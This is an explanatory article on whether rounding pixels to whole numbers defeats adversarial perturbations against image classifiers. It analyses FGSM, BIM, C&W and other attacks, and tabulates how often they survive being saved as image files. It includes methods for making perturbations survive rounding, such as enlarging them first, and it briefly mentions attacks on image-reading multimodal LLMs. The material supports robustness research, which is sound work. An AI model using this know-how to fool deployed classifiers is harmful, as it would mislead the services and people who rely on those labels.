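# Does pixel rounding protect image classifiers from adversarial perturbations?

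## What must an attacker deliver to a deployed image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "street sign". Most are neural networks, functions whose millions of internal numbers come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small, often unnoticeable change to a picture that an attacker computes to make the classifier mislabel it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2014, and researchers have since published many attacks and nearly as many defences.

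An ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many attack programs compute fractional changes to those numbers. When the attacker saves the result as an image file, the software rounds the fractions away, which sometimes makes the attack fail. How much this protects a classifier depends on what the attacker must deliver. An attack on a service that accepts only ordinary image files has to work in whole numbers, but if the attacker can pass fractional numbers straight to the network, the rounding never happens.

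### Pictures, perturbations and gradients

A greyscale pixel takes one of 256 values, from 0 for black to 255 for white. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting attacks, notes that a colour pixel has three such values, which gives about 16 million possible colours. One step on the scale is called a level and equals 1/255 of the full range. Inception v3, a Google network that appears in many attack papers, takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, so its input is 268,203 colour values. A perturbation is a list of 268,203 differences, one for each value.

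Researchers need a single number for the size of such a list of changes. The L∞ norm is the largest single change. The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Dividing it by the square root of the number of colour values gives the RMS size. Moving every value of an Inception picture by one level gives an L∞ norm of 1, an L2 norm of about 518 and an RMS size of 1. Moving only one value, by 100 levels, gives an L∞ norm of 100, an L2 norm of 100 and an RMS size of about 0.19. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. Papers also differ in their units. One level is about 0.0039 if the colour values run from 0 to 1, and about 0.0078 if they run from −1 to 1.

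Attackers mostly choose the changes using the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right label. For each colour value, the gradient gives how fast the loss rises when that value increases by a tiny amount. The calculation treats colour as continuous, so it does not account for the file format, which cannot store such tiny changes.

To compute the gradient directly, an attacker must know the network's architecture and all its internal numbers. An attacker with this knowledge is called white-box, and one without it is called black-box. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, distinguishes black-box attackers who can send the network pictures and observe its answers from those who cannot. Attackers without query access can still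 craft adversarial examples against a network of their own and hope that these transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. The share that transfer runs from a few percent to almost all, depending on the two networks and the data.

### From file to network

Suppose someone uploads a 1200 × 900 pixel photograph, saved as an 8-bit PNG, to a service that runs a ResNet, a common type of network. This version needs a 224 × 224 pixel input. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that resizing is so common because of fixed input sizes like this one.

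| Stage | Values | Can an outside attacker write here? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | Encoded whole numbers | Yes |
| Decoded array, 1200 × 900 × 3 | Whole numbers, 0 to 255 | Only through the file |
| Resized array, 224 × 224 × 3 | Weighted averages, fractional unless the service rounds them | No |
| Scaled array | Numbers from 0 to 1 | No |
| Network | Label or class probabilities | No |

Scaling pixel values to fractions gives the attacker no new values to use. A red value of 137 becomes 137/255, or 0.5373, and 138 becomes 0.5412, with no 8-bit value between them. If an attack program produces 0.5385, the red value would have to be 137.3, which the file cannot hold. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) makes the general point that the scaled input takes only as many different values as the original pixels did, even if it is stored as floating-point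 numbers. Resizing can produce values in between, because an average of several whole numbers need not be whole, but the service computes that average after the upload, when the attacker can no longer change the image.

According to *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), earlier studies of transfer attacks often fed attacked images directly into the victim network without resizing or cropping them, although a real attacker has no access to the victim's preprocessing. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) likewise treats an attacker who can reach only the input to preprocessing as more realistic.

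In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) distinguish real adversarial examples from integer ones. They write the deployed classifier as f = g ∘ T, where T scales a whole-number image and g is the network. Take an image d and its scaled version v = T(d). A real adversarial example is an array v′ of fractional values, close to v, for which g(v′) ≠ g(v). An integer adversarial example is a whole-number image d′, close to d, for which f(d′) ≠ f(d). To turn the real kind into the integer kind, the attacker undoes the scaling and then rounds the values, but the network often no longer gives the wrong label. Bu and colleagues found many complaints on GitHub from users whose adversarial examples had stopped working after they saved them.

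The same distinction narrows what counts as a "black-box" attack. Several published black-box attacks search by sending fractional arrays to the network and reading the output probabilities. Bu and colleagues argue that these are grey-box attacks, because the attacker has to bypass the service's own scaling step to submit such arrays. Someone who can only upload 8-bit files sees the service's outputs only for images with whole-number pixel values.

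### Two families of attack

Sign attacks move every colour value by the same amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and sets x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient). If ε is a whole number of levels, every value in the result is too. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended FGSM to the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time. They defined it on pixels from 0 to 255 with a step of exactly one level and clipped the total change at ε, so with a whole-number ε the picture remains a valid 8-bit image after every step. For a budget of 8 levels they took 10 steps. On the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet,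 a standard collection of photographs, even FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 at the smallest budget they tried, 2 levels.

In a minimum-distortion attack, the attacker searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. Szegedy's original attack, known as L-BFGS after its optimisation routine, did this. DeepFool treats the network as if flat planes separated its classes, steps towards the nearest plane, and repeats until the label changes. DDN raises the allowed distortion while the image still gets the right label and lowers it once the label is wrong. In the C&W attack, Carlini and Wagner minimise the size of the perturbation plus c times a penalty, then look for the smallest c that still works. The penalty measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score among the other labels, and it drops to zero once the two are equal. With no extra safety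 margin, which is their default, the search stops almost exactly on the boundary between two labels. This keeps the distortion small, but a slight later change to the image can push it back across the boundary. Carlini and Wagner knew this and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after they had rounded the result to a valid image. They remarked that earlier work had largely ignored the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers.

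### Does the attacker submit numbers or a file?

Later work largely continued to ignore rounding. Bonnet and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 computer-vision conferences and found that 88% produced arrays of fractional numbers, not images. They trace part of the confusion to the report on the NIPS contest, in which Kurakin and colleagues distinguish physical attacks, where a camera stands between attacker and network, from digital ones, where the attacker "can choose specific float32 values as input for the model" (float32 is a common format for fractional numbers). Their example of a digital attack is a PNG file that someone uploads to a web service, designed so that the service reads it incorrectly. The quoted passage comes from a list of attack scenarios and is not a contest rule. The contest's limits on perturbation size were whole numbers of pixel levels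 (4, 8, 12 or 16).

Bonnet and colleagues call it a misconception that a white-box attacker can feed a deployed classifier arbitrary numbers. The attacker can rebuild the network and feed that private copy anything, but the aim is to fool the deployed classifier. Even someone who has the source code of a social network's image tagger must post the picture in a format that the platform can read, such as TIFF or JPEG. A PNG file that makes the decoder produce arbitrary numbers would be an attack on the image-loading software, which ordinary security engineering already has rules against. They also ask why an attacker who could inject any floating-point number would stay within the range from 0 to 1, as nearly all the papers assume.

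This reply seems right for services that accept ordinary uploads. An 8-bit PNG decodes to whole numbers, so the PNG example doesn't support float32 access, even if "read incorrectly" just means misclassified. According to the contest report, rounding to 8 bits can also sometimes defeat the L-BFGS attack, which suggests that attackers can't always bypass the rounding.

Assuming float access is legitimate when testing a defence, because whole-number perturbations are a subset of fractional ones. A network that withstands every fractional perturbation up to a given size also withstands every whole-number one of that size. But it is misleading to report success against the bare network as success against a service, and researchers still do this. For example, *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) reports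 that FGSM fooled three networks on 90.8% to 100% of pictures with a step of 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about 0.13 of a level, which is too small a change to store in an 8-bit file. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which covers attacks against language models that accept images, reports that saving the picture as 8-bit integers and reloading it could break the attack.

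Some inputs can carry more than 8 bits per colour. PNG has a 16-bit mode with 65,536 values per colour, which divides each 8-bit level into 257 finer steps, and TIFF files can hold floating-point numbers. Medical and scientific images often exceed 8 bits, and some prediction interfaces accept a numerical array in place of a file. The attacker gains only if the service keeps the extra precision, since a decoder that reduces everything to 8 bits brings the rounding back. In an attack through a camera, the attacker supplies a physical object and the camera produces the whole-number pixel values. Blur and lighting are then much bigger obstacles than rounding. Kurakin and colleagues printed their attacked pictures, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the network.

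### Changes too small to store

Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation of why adversarial examples exist with the limited precision of images. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than one level. If the classes are well separated, a classifier should therefore give x and x + η the same label whenever the L∞ norm of η, its largest absolute entry, is below some ε small enough for the sensor or file format to discard. Ordinary training does not enforce this.

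Their explanation of why networks violate it needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a unit in the network computes w · x, with one weight for each colour value. Adding the perturbation η changes the result by w · η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in magnitude, the attacker gets the largest increase by giving each entry the magnitude ε and the sign of its weight. With n colour values and weights of average magnitude m, the sum then rises by ε · m · n. For a given m, this increase is proportional to n, even though the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

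For an Inception-sized picture and weights of size 0.001, changing every input value by a tenth of a level raises the weighted sum by about 27 if each change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.05, some 500 times less. This is why random noise of the same strength does so little harm.

Researchers disagree about whether real networks are linear enough for this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight line from a picture to its FGSM version crosses more of a network's linear pieces than a line in a random direction does, and concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. But Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's score changes almost linearly along the line from picture to adversarial example, with a correlation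 above 0.9, for the first 1,000 test images of two collections of small images. Both findings can be true, since a curve made of many short pieces may still rise almost evenly, and that overall rise is enough for small effects to add up.

The precision argument covers changes of less than one level, but the same sum works for changes large enough for a file to store. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to change GoogLeNet's label for an image with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Carlini and Wagner report that, in an extreme case, they made Inception v3 misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Under that restriction, a value of 136 can only become 137 and a value of 137 can only become 136, so the attacker cannot choose the direction of the change.

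## When does rounding erase a perturbation?

The original picture x already consists of whole numbers, so when a program saves the attacked version, only the perturbation u has fractions to lose. Writing R for rounding each entry to the nearest whole number,

R(x + u) = x + R(u).

Suppose a red value is 137 and the attack raises it by 0.3. The file then stores R(137.3) = 137 + R(0.3) = 137. If the attack raised it by 0.7, the file would store 138. The starting value makes no difference, so Bonnet and colleagues use this identity to reduce the problem to what rounding does to the perturbation u alone. The identity can fail in two minor cases, when the result falls outside the range 0 to 255 and software clips it, and when a program rounds exact halves to the nearest even number instead of always in the same direction.

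### Changes below half a level

If every entry of u is smaller than half a level, R(u) is zero everywhere and the saved file has the same pixel values as the original. The network receives the same picture, so it must give the same label. This holds for any network and any attack.

The guarantee covers some perturbations that are large by other measures, such as Euclidean length. An Inception-sized picture has n = 268,203 colour values, and rounding can erase a perturbation with a Euclidean length of almost 259 levels if it is spread evenly over them. A one-level change to a single colour value survives rounding, even though its length is only 1.

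The guarantee covers only changes that an 8-bit file cannot store, so it does not limit an attacker who uploads such files. Rounding leaves whole-number pixel values unchanged, so a service that rounded decoded PNG values would alter no upload, and every integer adversarial example that worked before would still work.

The guarantee also depends on rounding to the nearest whole number, which not all software does. *DMS* (2024), a paper on attacks that survive saving, lists rounding up and truncation (cutting off the decimals) as other common conversions. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes truncation as the typical choice among attack papers that convert to whole numbers at all. Truncation turns 137.01 into 137 but 136.99 into 136, so even a tiny decrease from 137 lowers the stored value by a full level. If every entry of u is non-zero and smaller than one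 level, the stored change is −1 wherever u is negative and 0 wherever it is positive. This equals darkening the whole picture by half a level and adding a sign attack of half a level, so truncation can strengthen an attack that rounding to the nearest whole number would have erased.

Some attackers round after every step of an iterative attack. If a step changes every pixel value by less than half a level, rounding restores the previous image, and Zhang and colleagues describe the iteration as wasted. If the step size is fixed and the attack has no randomness, every later iteration is wasted too, because the gradient stays the same. Attackers who round only at the end can accumulate small steps. For example, ten steps of 0.1 levels in the same direction add up to one full level.

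### Sign attacks vanish or grow

A sign attack moves every colour value by the same amount ε, so rounding affects them all equally, except those that reach the ends of the scale. If ε is below 0.5 levels, rounding erases the attack. If ε is between 0.5 and 1, rounding increases every change to a full level, so saving the image nearly doubles an attack of 0.51 levels. An attack of 1.4 levels shrinks to 1, and one of 1.6 grows to 2. In Bonnet and colleagues' formula, the squared Euclidean length after rounding is n · R(ε)², where n is the number of colour values and R(ε) is ε rounded to the nearest level.

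They saw almost exactly this step when they ran FGSM against a ResNet-18. Attacks smaller than half a level had no effect after rounding, while larger ones fooled the network on almost all images, as an attack of one full level does.

Because of this jump, the reported size of a perturbation can differ from the size tested. An attack reported to succeed on saved images at ε = 0.6 levels was tested at one level. The difference matters less as ε grows, because rounding never moves an entry by more than half a level. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects the success of FGSM at ε = 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale. This is 25.5 levels, so rounding can change the attack's size by at most 2%.

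### Perturbations with unequal entries

Most minimum-distortion attacks change some colour values much more than others, so rounding erases some changes and enlarges others. To predict the overall effect of rounding, Bonnet and colleagues treat the perturbation u as a random vector of fixed Euclidean length ρ that is equally likely to point in any direction. They assume that the attacker computed u without taking rounding into account, and they ignore clipping.

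If the typical entry spans several levels, its fractional part is about equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers. The rounding error q = R(u) − u then has a uniform distribution between −½ and ½, with mean zero and mean square 1/12, and it is uncorrelated with u. The squared lengths simply add, and the expected squared length after rounding is

ρ² + n/12.

Large perturbations therefore get slightly longer. For the Inception-sized picture, n/12 is about 22,350, the square of about 150 levels. The increase per colour value is small. An RMS size of 5 levels becomes 5.008, and an RMS size of 1 becomes 1.04.

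The two papers state that this rule holds when ρ is much larger than one rounding step, but that is not enough for a large picture. The relevant quantity is the RMS size, ρ/√n. A perturbation with ρ = 50 levels, spread over n = 268,203 values, has an RMS size of 0.097, and rounding erases practically all of it. A perturbation of the same Euclidean length can therefore survive rounding in a small picture but be vulnerable to it in a large one. For example, a length of 344 levels gives an RMS size of about 12 in a 28 × 28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, but 0.66 in a 299 × 299 colour photograph.

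For small perturbations Bonnet and colleagues calculate the distribution of the rounded entries directly. The chance that an entry reaches ℓ − ½ levels in size, and so becomes at least ℓ after rounding, equals the share of directions that fall inside a double cone around that colour value's axis. With hundreds of thousands of values, each entry closely follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation ρ/√n, and the chance is about 2(1 − Φ((ℓ − ½)√n/ρ)), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. (Both papers print a different approximation, 2Φ(√n·c/2) with c = (ℓ − ½)/ρ, which would give probabilities above 1 and looks like a misprint.)

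For a picture of 299 × 299 pixels, they find that rounding shortens the perturbation when its RMS size is below about 0.28 levels (a mean square of about 0.08). Under the Gaussian approximation, almost no entry reaches 1.5 levels at these sizes, so the mean squared change after rounding is almost equal to the share of values that move by one level. At an RMS size of 0.2, that share is 1.2%, and rounding reduces the mean square from 0.04 to 0.012. At 0.3, the share is 9.6%, and the mean square rises slightly, from 0.09 to 0.096.

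The threshold describes an average over random directions, so a particular attack may not follow it. Rounding erases a sign attack of 0.49 levels, even though that attack is well above the threshold. It also preserves a 100-level change to a single colour value, whose RMS size of 0.19 is well below the threshold.

### How much of the attack's effect survives

The length of a perturbation is also a poor guide to how much of the increase in the loss remains after rounding, which is what an attacker wants to know. The following worked example is an original calculation, not a published result.

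We assume that the loss is linear, so a perturbation u raises it by g · u, where g is the gradient. We also assume that the entries of g follow a Gaussian distribution and that the attacker moves along the gradient, so u is proportional to g, with an RMS size of s levels. Each entry of u is then s · z, where z is a standard Gaussian variable, and the corresponding entry of g is a constant times the same z.

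Before rounding, the average contribution of a colour value to the attack is proportional to s · E(z²) = s. Rounding replaces s · z by a whole number, which goes up by one each time s · z passes ½, 1½, 2½ and so on, and goes down in the same way on the negative side. The threshold at ℓ − ½ adds the average of z over all cases where z exceeds (ℓ − ½)/s, with the other cases counting as zero. For a Gaussian number this average is φ((ℓ − ½)/s), where φ is the height of the bell curve. Counting both sides and dividing by the original effect s gives the share that survives:

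(2/s) · Σ φ((ℓ − ½)/s), summed over ℓ = 1, 2, 3, ...

| RMS size before rounding | Colour values that change | RMS size after rounding | Share of effect that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost none | Almost 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 62% | 1.04 | 1.00 |

Most of the transition happens between s = 0.2 and s = 0.5 levels. From about s = 0.3 upwards, the missing share is close to 2 · exp(−2π²s²), which drops to about one part in 8,000 at s = 0.7.

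At an RMS size of about 0.29, rounding leaves the perturbation's length unchanged on average but removes almost 40% of its effect. This is because the rounded perturbation changes a few values by a full level and no longer points along the gradient.

A minimum-distortion attack that stops exactly on the decision boundary can fail after rounding even if the perturbation keeps 99% of its effect. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason some attacks succeed less often after rounding. Tondi (2018), in *Pixel-domain Adversarial Examples Against CNN-based Manipulation Detectors*, reports that small perturbations tend to cancel out when rounded to pixel values.

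An attacker can often easily recover the effect that rounding removes by enlarging the perturbation first. In the Inception-sized picture with s = 0.2, only about 3,300 of the 268,203 values change after rounding, and 82% of the effect is gone. If the attacker multiplies the perturbation by 1.5 before rounding, s becomes 0.3 and about 25,700 values, or 10%, change by one level. Together, these changes raise the classifier's loss by 99.5% as much as the original perturbation did without rounding.

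This works because the perturbation is proportional to the gradient. The entries that exceed half a level have the largest gradients, so rounding keeps the changes to the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive. Each of these changes becomes a full level, which is nearly always more than the attacker originally intended, and the excess makes up for the many small changes that rounding removes. The perturbation also becomes larger overall, with an RMS size of 0.31 levels in the saved file compared with 0.2 in the fractional version. Zhang and colleagues use a related correction within their attack, searching for a scale at which the rounded perturbation has the intended length. Attackers can also choose whether to round each value up or down. *DMS* uses the gradient to make this choice.

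### Why rounding error does not cancel a larger attack

Even when a perturbation is too large for rounding to erase, rounding changes almost every entry, often by a quarter of a level or more. These few hundred thousand errors mostly cancel each other, as random noise did in the earlier example of a weighted sum, so they do little to disrupt the attack.

The Gaussian example shows how unequal the two effects are. A sign attack of one level raises a linear loss by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the gradient entries have standard deviation σ, this is about 0.80 · σ · n. Independent rounding errors, uniform between −½ and ½, change the loss by zero on average, with a standard deviation of σ · √(n/12). The ratio of the two is 2.76 · √n, or about 1,400 for the Inception-sized picture. (This too is an original calculation. A one-level sign attack already consists of whole numbers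 and has no rounding error of its own, so it serves here only as a measure of size.)

The rounding errors together have a Euclidean length of about 150 levels, but almost all of that is in directions that do not affect a linear loss. Their component along the gradient has a standard deviation of only about 0.29 levels, however large the picture is. An attacker who goes past the boundary by a Euclidean distance of one level therefore has a margin of more than three standard deviations against this noise.

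Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove a general version of this in *Robustness of classifiers*. To change a linear classifier's label, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of input values. For the photographs in their tests, √d was about 400. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), put the factor at 15 or more for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs.

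Training networks on images with random noise gave them little or no resistance to attack, which also suggests that such noise does not resemble an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with added random noise of the same maximum size as their sign attack. The sign attack still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% with two kinds of noise, against 89.4% for a network trained without any. Training on attacked images lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

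### Where the assumptions break down

The cancellation requires rounding errors that are independent of the gradient, and for small perturbations they are not. If an entry u is smaller than half a level in magnitude, it rounds to zero, so its rounding error is exactly −u. In an attack along the gradient, these errors point opposite to the gradient. The n/12 rule and the comparison with random noise therefore apply only to larger perturbations, and rounding can erase smaller ones completely.

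Rounding errors are not independent in a sign attack of any size. At ε = 1.4, rounding shrinks every pixel's change by 0.4 levels, so the errors add up across the picture and remove 29% of the attack's effect on a linear loss. At ε = 1.6, every change grows by 0.4 levels, which adds 25% to the effect. For sign attacks of at least one level, rounding never removes more than a third of the effect. The worst case is an ε just below 1.5, which rounds to 1, and the largest possible percentage reduction falls as ε grows.

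The identity at the start of this section no longer holds when rounding is coarser. If a defender allows only multiples of 32, for example, the original picture no longer consists of allowed values, so the rounding error depends on the picture as well as on the perturbation. A value of 143 rounds to 128, but 145 rounds to 160, so a change of two levels can become a change of 32. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) describes such rounding as noise whose pattern follows the local pixel intensities, which makes it more like an adversarial perturbation than random noise is.

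Even slight alignment makes a large difference in an image with so many values. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose a perturbation only within a randomly selected subspace of m dimensions. The smallest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum. If m is 1% of d, this factor is 10, compared with about 400 for a single random direction. An attacker who can steer a small part of the rounding error therefore gains far more than would be expected if the error were random noise.

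It is less clear how far linearity holds. Fawzi and colleagues extend their proof to curved decision boundaries if the curvature is small enough. In the four networks they measured, two trained on small images and two on photographs, the average result stayed within 10% of the √(d/m) prediction down to m = d/100. Cross-sections of the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met. However, the proof permits less curvature as m/d shrinks. Their curvature estimate from one set of cross-sections was small enough at m = d/1,000, but for a photograph with 150,000 colour values this is still about 150 dimensions, so the estimate does not establish the result for one purely random direction.

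Bonnet and colleagues found that the linear approximation of their loss was often poor for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. It was much better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which they suspect is due to that network's small gradients. Carlini and Wagner found nearly linear scores, but they measured the network's raw score for the target label, before the final step that converts scores into probabilities. Bonnet and colleagues used the difference between two probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1 even if the raw scores change evenly. Some of the poor fit may therefore come from the conversion to probabilities.

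Real gradients need not be Gaussian either. If a few pixels dominate, they exceed half a level at a smaller RMS size, so more of the effect survives than the table shows for that size. If the entries are nearly equal in size, the outcome approaches the all-or-nothing behaviour of a sign attack. The figures of 0.18 and 0.66 are therefore rough guides for perturbations of 0.2 and 0.3 levels. Finding out whether a particular attack has survived requires running the classifier on the saved file.

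## How much do published attacks lose when saved as images?

Some attacks lose none of their successes when their output is saved as an ordinary image, and others lose nine out of ten. Bu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 20 publicly available tools. They counted how often each tool's fractional pixel values fooled the network, then counted again after the values were converted to whole numbers. The table shows results for 11 of the tools.

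| Attack | Test pictures and network | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100 photographs, Inception v3 | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA | 100 photographs, VGG19 | 96% | 96% |
| FGSM | 10,000 handwritten digits, LeNet-1 | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| GenAttack | 100 photographs, Inception v3 | 100% | 91% |
| L-BFGS | 100 photographs, Inception v3 | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | 100 photographs, Inception v3 | 100% | 53% |
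| Boundary Attack | 100 photographs, VGG19 | 100% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 100 photographs, ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% |
| Bandits | 100 photographs, Inception v3 | 94% | 11% |
| C&W | 100 photographs, Inception v3 | 100% | 10% |
| ZOO | 100 photographs, Inception v3 | 58% | 6% |

JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels. NES-PGD, Bandits and ZOO estimate the gradient from the network's outputs, and GenAttack improves its perturbations with a genetic algorithm. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small steps.

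Of the 20 tools, 14 lost some successes and eight lost more than half. Bu and colleagues ran each tool's original code with its default settings, so the networks, pictures and goals differ between tools. For example, most of the attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, while DeepFool could produce any wrong label. Bu and colleagues warn that comparing tools may therefore be unfair.

The sample is also small, with one photograph from each of 100 ImageNet classes. An attack that succeeds on 10 of the 100 could have a true success rate of about 5% to 17%, and the results for DeepFool and the Boundary Attack are too close to rank. But chance can't explain the difference between BIM's 100% and C&W's 10%.

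In their 2019 preprint, Bu and colleagues also examined 35 methods on paper and judged that rounding could affect 29 of them. The 2021 journal version reduces the count to 28 because it reclassifies one verification method as working on whole numbers, although its abstract still says 29. The results for the 20 tools are the same in both versions.

### Step size and stopping point

BIM loses nothing because it changes pixels by whole levels. FGSM's default change was 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 76.5 levels, so saving the pictures altered each change by only half a level, and the attack succeeded on three fewer pictures in 10,000. When Bu and colleagues set the change to exactly 76 levels, the loss disappeared.

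The attacks that lose the most change pixel values by fractional amounts and try to stay close to the original picture. C&W and DeepFool minimize distortion, so they stop at the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack starts on the misclassified side and also ends at the boundary.

Where an attack stops can greatly affect how many of its successes are lost in conversion. Foolbox, a library of attack programs, adds a binary search to BIM by default. After BIM has found a picture that fools the network, the search moves back along the straight line towards the original to find the closest point that still fools it. This makes the reported perturbation smaller, but it also turns whole-number changes into fractions and leaves the picture almost exactly on the boundary. Bu and colleagues found that switching on the search raised the share of BIM's successes lost in conversion from 0% to 90%.

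If rounding errors were random and the boundary nearly flat, rounding would push a picture on the boundary back across it about half the time, so lying on the boundary does not by itself explain a loss of 90%. NES-PGD's loss of 47% is close to half. A loss of 70% or more suggests that rounding also removed much of the attack's effect, as it does when most changes are smaller than half a level.

Larger perturbations can also fail if they stop at the decision boundary. Bonnet and colleagues used a version of projected gradient descent to attack four pictures on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained one, then saved the results as PNG files. All four attacks on the ordinary network failed after saving, including three with RMS sizes of 0.23, 0.31 and 0.33 levels. Only one of the four attacks on the adversarially trained network survived. A street sign and a baseball picture went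 back to their correct labels despite perturbations of 7.16 and 9.84 levels. Rounding hardly changes the size or direction of such large perturbations, so these attacks must have barely crossed the boundary. The four pictures are hand-picked examples with visible distortion, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

### Did Carlini and Wagner underestimate the loss?

In the paper that introduced C&W, Carlini and Wagner wrote that rounding "will slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example". They counted only successes that survived rounding. If rounding spoiled an example, they could repair it with a search that changed one pixel value at a time, and they report that this search never failed. This would explain why they called the degradation slight despite a drop from 100% to 10%. In the same passage, they say that the effects of rounding "cannot be ignored" for perturbations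 as small as theirs.

The 10% figure comes from running C&W without the repair search. Bu and colleagues also tested a version with the search, obtained from Carlini, that works only on handwritten digits. On those digits, plain C&W kept 88% of its successes when any wrong label counted and 75% when it had to produce a specific label chosen in advance. With the search, it kept 100% in both cases.

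In the same experiment, 68% of plain C&W attacks on photographs still worked after rounding when any wrong label counted, and 24% when the attacker had chosen the label. Rounding therefore does more damage to attacks on photographs than to attacks on digits, and more when the attacker needs a particular label. The remark about slight degradation fits the digits fairly well, but it is misleading for someone who runs the released program on photographs and saves the output without checking it.

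C&W survived at rates of 10%, 24% and 68%, so survival depends on the goal and settings as well as on the attack.

### A larger perturbation instead of a failure

Success rates can understate the effect of rounding if the attacker is allowed to use a larger perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tested several attacks with and without rounding and recorded the success rate and the average Euclidean length of the perturbation. They also counted successes within a fixed length. For photographs, this limit was 1 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which equals a length of 255 levels, or an RMS size of about 0.49 levels.

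| Attack on Inception v3 | Rounding | Success at any length | Average length | Success within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, 5 × 20 iterations | No | 100% | 1.37 | 23% |
| C&W, 5 × 20 iterations | Yes | 100% | 1.70 | 0% |
| PGD₂, 100 iterations | No | 95% | 1.11 | 61% |
| PGD₂, 100 iterations | Yes | 100% | 1.85 | 0% |
| DDN, 100 iterations | No | 100% | 0.28 | 99% |
| DDN, 100 iterations | Yes | 100% | 0.43 | 97% |

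PGD₂ is an iterative attack that follows the gradient while keeping the perturbation's Euclidean length within a limit. Zhang and colleagues tried several limits on each image and kept the shortest perturbation that worked. If a short perturbation failed after rounding, they used a longer one, so the overall success rate stayed high. When the limit was fixed, however, rounding cut the success rate from 61% to zero.

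DDN did much better because it rounds at the end of every iteration, so later iterations can correct the damage. Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on their own attack, boundary projection, which moves along the decision boundary to shorten the perturbation. All versions reached 100% success after 100 iterations. The average perturbation length was 0.32 with rounding after every iteration and 1.43, about 4.5 times as long, with rounding only at the end.

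C&W's success rate after rounding was 100% here, compared with 10% in the 20-tool study, but here any wrong label counted as a success and C&W ran for only 100 iterations in total. Its perturbations had an average RMS size of about 0.67 levels before rounding, large enough for most of the effect to survive. A longer search would probably have found smaller, more fragile perturbations.

Rounding made little difference on small pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, C&W succeeded within the size limit of 0.7 on 81% of pictures, both with and without rounding. That limit corresponds to an RMS size of 3.2 levels because each picture has only 3,072 colour values. For handwritten digits, the limit was about 18 levels.

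The two sets of results are only roughly comparable, because the runs probably differed in more than rounding. PGD₂'s overall success rose from 95% to 100% with rounding, and FGSM's perturbations tripled in average length, which rounding alone would not cause for a sign attack of that size. Even so, the drop in success within the limit is too large to dismiss.

### Why truncation can preserve an attack

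The method of conversion can matter as much as the attack. *DMS* compares rounding to the nearest whole number with truncation and with always rounding up. Its tests sample 1,000 pictures each from ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The results for C&W are surprising:

| Pictures and network | Truncation | Nearest | Always up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Inception v3 | 88.64% | 24.08% | 87.80% |
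| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 73.17% | 92.24% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 82.00% | 24.59% | 81.37% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 78.95% | 27.21% | 79.20% |

Nearest rounding introduces the smallest error of the three methods, yet it lowers the attacks' success rate by far the most. The extra noise from truncation and rounding up is unlikely to explain the difference, because random changes of one level rarely alter a label. Darkening can't be the main cause either, since truncation darkens a picture and rounding up brightens it, but the two give almost the same success rate. Pictures that the network already got wrong can't explain the difference, because they would count equally under all three methods.

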